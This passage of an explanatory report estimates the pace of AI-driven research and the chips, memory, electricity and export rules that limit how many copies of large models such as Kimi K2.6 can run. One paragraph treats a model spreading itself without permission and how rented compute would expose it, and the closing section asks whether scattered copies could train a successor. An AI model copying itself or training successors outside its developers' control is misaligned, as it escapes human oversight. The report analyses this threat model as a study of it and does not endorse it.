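- **Explosion:** AI's boost to research grows from perhaps 20% to 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times, and AI overcomes each bottleneck as it appears.
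- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the work, but each round of research brings too little improvement to drive the next.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks a lot, while others stay slow and limit the whole process.
- **Expanding pie:** Further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, so people remain essential even if progress is fast.

The same evidence can fit several of these. In 2025, for example, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. Likewise, rapid automation of coding could be the start of an explosion, or it could happen just because coding is unusually easy to describe and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data might not resolve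 the dispute in advance, because both sides can explain why a trend that goes against them will soon reverse.

Even so, some observations would favor one picture over another. Evidence for the expanding pie would be stronger if people kept moving into new kinds of research work as AI took over their old tasks, and weaker if no new tasks appeared and people simply had less to do. The case for a lasting human bottleneck would be weaker if AI could handle poorly specified projects lasting months and keep what it learned from one project to the next. None of these observations would distinguish an explosion from a fizzle, though, because automation increases in both.

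Participants also disagreed about whether an AI that excelled at AI research would be good at much else. It might learn new subjects from very little data, or it might need costly training in each one. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate only in easily checked subjects, such as coding and mathematics, than in every subject. Measuring how many examples each new model needs to learn an unfamiliar job would help show which view is right.

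To distinguish an explosion from a fizzle, researchers need to know how much progress comes from better AI and how much from extra people and chips. Ho and Whitfill propose giving teams randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much a shortage slows them down. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper start: asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A company could also fix a few teams' staff and chips for a year or two and upgrade only their AI. If each doubling of software efficiency took those teams less time than the last, r would be above 1 even with limited compute.

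## What hardware and energy does each copy need, and how far can copies spread?

The estimates of r assume that doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, each a running copy of a model. Copying the model's file takes almost no resources, but a running copy needs memory for its weights, processors for its calculations, and electricity.

### One copy of a trillion-weight model

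Most leading American companies keep the size of their models secret, but Moonshot publishes the specifications of its Kimi models. Kimi K2.6 is smaller than Kimi K3 and an easier example to work through. According to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*, it has 1 trillion weights, uses 32 billion of them for each token and accepts up to 256,000 tokens of input.

It can skip the rest because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain hundreds of small networks, called experts, and the model picks a few for each token. The server still has to keep every expert in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

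At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take a terabyte of memory. It has to be fast memory next to the processors, since the server reads weights again for every token. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of such memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. One copy of Kimi K2.6 fits, with 128 gigabytes to spare. At full load, the server draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly what eight average American homes use.

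Some open-weight models are larger. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would need two of these servers, or one newer server with more memory per chip. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Moonshot's tests included the H200, so K3 doesn't depend on the newest hardware. Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model* lists two other Chinese models with 1.6 trillion weights each.

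Sending a terabyte over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, which many homes now have, takes:

8 × 10^12 bits / 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

Inside a data center, a 400-gigabit link could do it in 20 seconds.

Running the copy costs much more than sending it. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour accounts for only $1 of the $24. The rest pays mostly for the chips and the building, so a chip shortage affects the price more than the cost of power does.

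### How many conversations fit on a server

Each conversation also needs working memory. A transformer's attention layers look back at earlier tokens, so the server stores some numbers for every token so far. Moonshot's K2 models have 61 layers and store 576 numbers per token in each. At two bytes per number, that makes:

61 × 576 × 2 ≈ 70,000 bytes per token

A conversation of 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words, therefore takes 0.56 gigabytes, and one that fills the 256,000-token limit takes 18 gigabytes. The spare 128 gigabytes could hold about 200 ordinary conversations or seven of the longest.

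All 200 conversations share one set of weights. The server can produce one token for each of them in one pass through its memory. Eight H200s can read about 38 terabytes a second, so a pass through 1.1 terabytes takes 29 milliseconds. Each conversation therefore gets up to 34 tokens a second, for a total of nearly 7,000. Serving only one person would give that person faster responses but waste most of the server's capacity.

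A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the server uses as much power as 500 brains. Each of its 200 conversations uses 50 watts, two and a half times a brain's power, but produces about 25 words a second, roughly ten times as fast as people speak. The server uses about 2 joules per word, while a speaking person's brain uses about 8.

This comparison favors the server, because a brain also sees, controls a body and keeps learning while it talks. The comparison also depends on conversations being short. A coding agent that works for hours may fill its whole token limit. If the server ran only seven such agents, each would use about 1.4 kilowatts, as much as 70 brains.

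### Why copies are cheap for whoever trained the model

A company that has just trained a model already has the chips to run a huge number of copies. Suppose that the model uses N weights for each token and trains on D tokens. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training takes about 6N per token, because working backward from the error takes roughly another 4N. The whole training run therefore takes 6ND operations. In the same time, the same cluster could generate at most:

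6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

The size of the model cancels out. Moonshot trained the first Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion tokens. If such a run takes 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the cluster could generate:

(3 × 15 × 10^12) / (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 5.8 million tokens a second

That is enough for about 116,000 streams of text at 50 tokens a second each. For comparison, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives Kimi K3's output speed as 62 tokens a second.

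The real number would be much lower, mainly because of the time spent waiting for memory. During training, the cluster has the whole text in advance, so it can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. When a model generates text, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

The figures for Kimi K2.6 give a rough idea of the difference. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H200's peak at 16-bit precision, the 90-day training run needs about 930 chips, or 116 servers. At nearly 7,000 tokens a second per server, they could run about 16,000 streams, a seventh of the theoretical maximum.

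Other things would lower the number further. Looking back over long texts takes calculation that the 2N formula ignores. Agents also have to read documents as well as write, and they often wait for a program or test to finish. The company will also want some of the chips for customers and for its next model.

Even so, 16,000 streams that run around the clock probably outnumber the research staff of any AI company. The company could start them without buying anything new, though a shortage of chips for experiments would limit how much research they did.

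### How many chips there are and who has them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. At eight per copy, those 16 million could run about 2 million copies of Kimi K2.6 if they did nothing else. This figure is rough because H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, not memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them couldn't hold a terabyte.

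AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, has held up well so far. It predicted growth from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027, a rate that implied about 18 million by the end of 2025.

The computing capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run agents has grown faster. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports 4.6-fold growth, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on this estimate, explains that Epoch AI calculated how many requests each chip could handle at once if every request had 262,000 tokens of stored context. By that measure, one Nvidia GB300 matches eight H200s, partly because it has more and faster memory and better links between chips.

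These figures are calculated, and in a test with Kimi K3 the GB300 handled only about half as much as predicted. Epoch AI also expects slower growth, since its model gives Nvidia's next generation only a 2.2-fold advantage over the GB300.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. More than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). The companies that develop the leading models, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or less than 40% of the chips that were running, according to the sum of the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

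Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people can run it on a large scale without renting chips from a company that knows how much they use. A thousand copies of the smaller K2.6 would take 8,000 chips and 10 megawatts, and would cost $24,000 an hour at $3 per chip per hour. A cloud company would easily notice that much use on a bill, although it might not know what its customer was running. The same limits would apply to a model that tried to spread without permission. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading models were improving quickly at many of the separate skills needed to spread this way, but did not yet pose a credible threat of doing so.

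The records also miss some chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. At $350,000 per server, that would be about 8,600 servers, each able to run a copy of Kimi K2.6.

### Electricity and grid connections

A 10-kilowatt server running all year uses about 88 megawatt-hours, so a million copies of Kimi K2.6, each on its own server, would use about 88 terawatt-hours a year. That is 0.3% of the world's electricity consumption in 2025, which the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours.

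Data centers of every kind used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 1.7% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In April 2026 the agency expected their use to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030. In November it raised the forecast to 1,000, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The IEA tracks 93 data centers built specifically for AI. Their estimated capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and should reach about 50 gigawatts when they are complete. If each copy of Kimi K2.6 ran on one 10-kilowatt server, 50 gigawatts would be enough for 5 million copies.

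The world has enough electricity for this, but delivering it where it's needed takes time. Planned data centers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than those grids can supply at peak, and the IEA doesn't expect companies to build them all. A renewable power plant takes one to five years to complete, while work on transmission lines can take three to five times longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

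Some developers avoid the wait by burning natural gas on site. The IEA calculates that these developers need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center uses to keep the supply reliable. Gas turbines are also in short supply.

High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that holds a model's weights, is also scarce, and in April the IEA expected the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Memory may limit running copies more than power does, because a server with spare power but too little memory can't hold the model.

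Power limits computing less as chips become more efficient. The record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Together these figures imply that the largest sites get about 40% more computing from each watt every year.

The energy needed for a given task has fallen much faster, at least tenfold a year by the IEA's estimate, because software has improved as well. But total consumption keeps rising because people find more demanding uses. Agents, video generation and long chains of reasoning can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

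### The American rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A 2023 rule also banned exporting them to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. But the rule didn't expressly cover renting, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could apparently still use them in someone else's data center. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

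Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a supplier needs a license to send covered chips to any data center in the world that it knows will give restricted companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or 21 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit works out at:

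12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750 H100s or H200s.

With H200s, that is enough for about 94 copies of Kimi K2.6 and 19,000 ordinary conversations. A Chinese company could serve a medium-sized business this way, but it couldn't run a popular chatbot. In theory, 750 chips could also repeat the training run of the first Kimi K2 in under four months. But if experiments took nine times as much compute as the final run, as they apparently did at OpenAI in 2024, the whole project would take about three years.

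The limit applies to one data center or to several that share work. It probably restricts training more than running copies, because copies in separate places don't need to share anything.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data center needs authorization if it starts using them to provide a restricted company with more computing power than the limit. Operators already doing this have 90 days to get a license. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers need a license when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for restricted companies. Commercial recommendation systems, like those of online shops, are exempt.

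The United States has also loosened some controls on chip exports. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing sales of H200-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The conditions include checks on who uses the chips remotely.

Chinese chips are an alternative, but China is still far behind in large-scale computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. None of these rules affects weights that are already public, which anyone with enough hardware can run.

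### Getting the same ability from less hardware

The easiest way to save memory is quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. With four bits, a weight can have only 16 different values. Suppose a group of 32 weights all lie between −0.8 and 0.7. The file can store one step size, 0.1, for the whole group, and each weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.1. A weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2, but a large network can usually tolerate many such small errors.

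Moonshot designed Kimi K2.6 to use four-bit weights, which shrink the model from a terabyte to a little over half that. The same eight-chip server then has room for roughly 1,000 ordinary conversations instead of 200, and the power per conversation falls from 50 watts to 10, half what a brain uses. The 116 servers from the training example would have enough memory for nearly 80,000 streams instead of 16,000, although computation might become the limit at that scale.

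Quantization can't keep shrinking models for long. Even at one bit per weight, a trillion weights take up 125 gigabytes, about four times the memory of Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090. A desktop computer with enough ordinary memory can already run such a model, but slowly. If each token requires reading 32 billion weights at four bits each, that is 16 gigabytes per token, so a computer that reads 100 gigabytes a second can produce only about six tokens a second, and only for one person.

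A model needs fewer weights to fit on a gaming card. One way to make a good small model is distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from a large "teacher". For example, a training text might have only "milk" after "the child drank the", while a teacher might give "milk" a probability of 70%, "water" 20% and "car" almost nothing. The student learns from all these probabilities, so it gets more information from each sentence than the text alone provides. Developers can also just train the student on the teacher's written answers.

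In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported testing two ways to improve the reasoning of a model with 32 billion weights. Trial and reward raised the model's score on a hard math competition to 47%, while training on a much larger model's written solutions raised it to 73%. The larger model scored 80%.

Distillation can also weaken the effect of limits on chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which calculated that having 16 times as much training compute should put American companies about 13 months ahead of Chinese ones. It also found that Chinese companies can close about half of that gap by distilling American models. The estimate is uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how much of their training data came from a rival's model. Distillation also requires an existing model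 to learn from, so it spreads existing abilities much better than it creates new ones.

Better data and training methods also make small models more capable. In 2024 Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed a measure of this:

capability density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of weights a standard reference model would need to perform equally well. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a model with 10 billion weights that matches a 20-billion-weight reference model has a density of 2. Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density among open-weight models had doubled about every three and a half months, a trend they called the "densing law".

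At four bits each, about 50 billion weights would fit on a 32-gigabyte gaming card and leave some working memory. A trillion-weight model is 20 times as large, which is 4.3 doublings. If the trend continues, a model as capable as Kimi K2.6 should run on such a card after:

4.3 × 3.5 ≈ 15 months

Epoch AI measured this delay directly in 2025 and found that models small enough to run on one top gaming graphics card matched the benchmark performance of the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

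Both results probably make the delay look shorter than it is for real work, because developers can train a model for the benchmarks and a small model can store fewer facts. Epoch AI estimates that even large open-weight models, which need a server, were six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tests in October 2026. The densing law is also a trend over only a few years, and it can't continue forever, because a given ability must require some minimum model size.

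While this trend lasts, though, density doubles every three and a half months, which is about an 11-fold increase a year. If the world's AI compute also grows 2.6-fold a year, the world could run about 28 times as many copies of a model of fixed ability each year. Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has also fallen, by between 9- and 900-fold a year depending on the level. So a shortage of chips can keep the newest models scarce, but it is unlikely to keep any particular level of ability scarce for more than a few years.

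### Running a copy is not the same as training a successor

The server that runs Kimi K2.6 for hundreds of people would need about 28 years to repeat the training of the first Kimi K2, even if it did nothing else and had enough memory. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run in its published figures, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take the same server about 5,000 years.

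A copy on one server could still improve its own scaffold, write training data or train a small adapter. But to train a full successor of its own size in a reasonable time, it would need hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. This would be difficult for copies scattered around the world, because in the simplest method they exchange an update for every weight after each training step. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, each exchange would take about 2.2 hours over a gigabit connection, so 10,000 steps would take two and a half years. Researchers have trained smaller models over the internet by exchanging updates less often and compressing them, but the leading companies still train mainly in large data centers with very fast links.

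Training a model of a given ability also takes less compute each year. If software efficiency triples every year, which is near the low end of current estimates, then by 2029 one server could match that first Kimi K2 run with about a year of training. But Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If both trends continue, a single server will be able to train better models each year but will fall further behind the companies that train the best ones.
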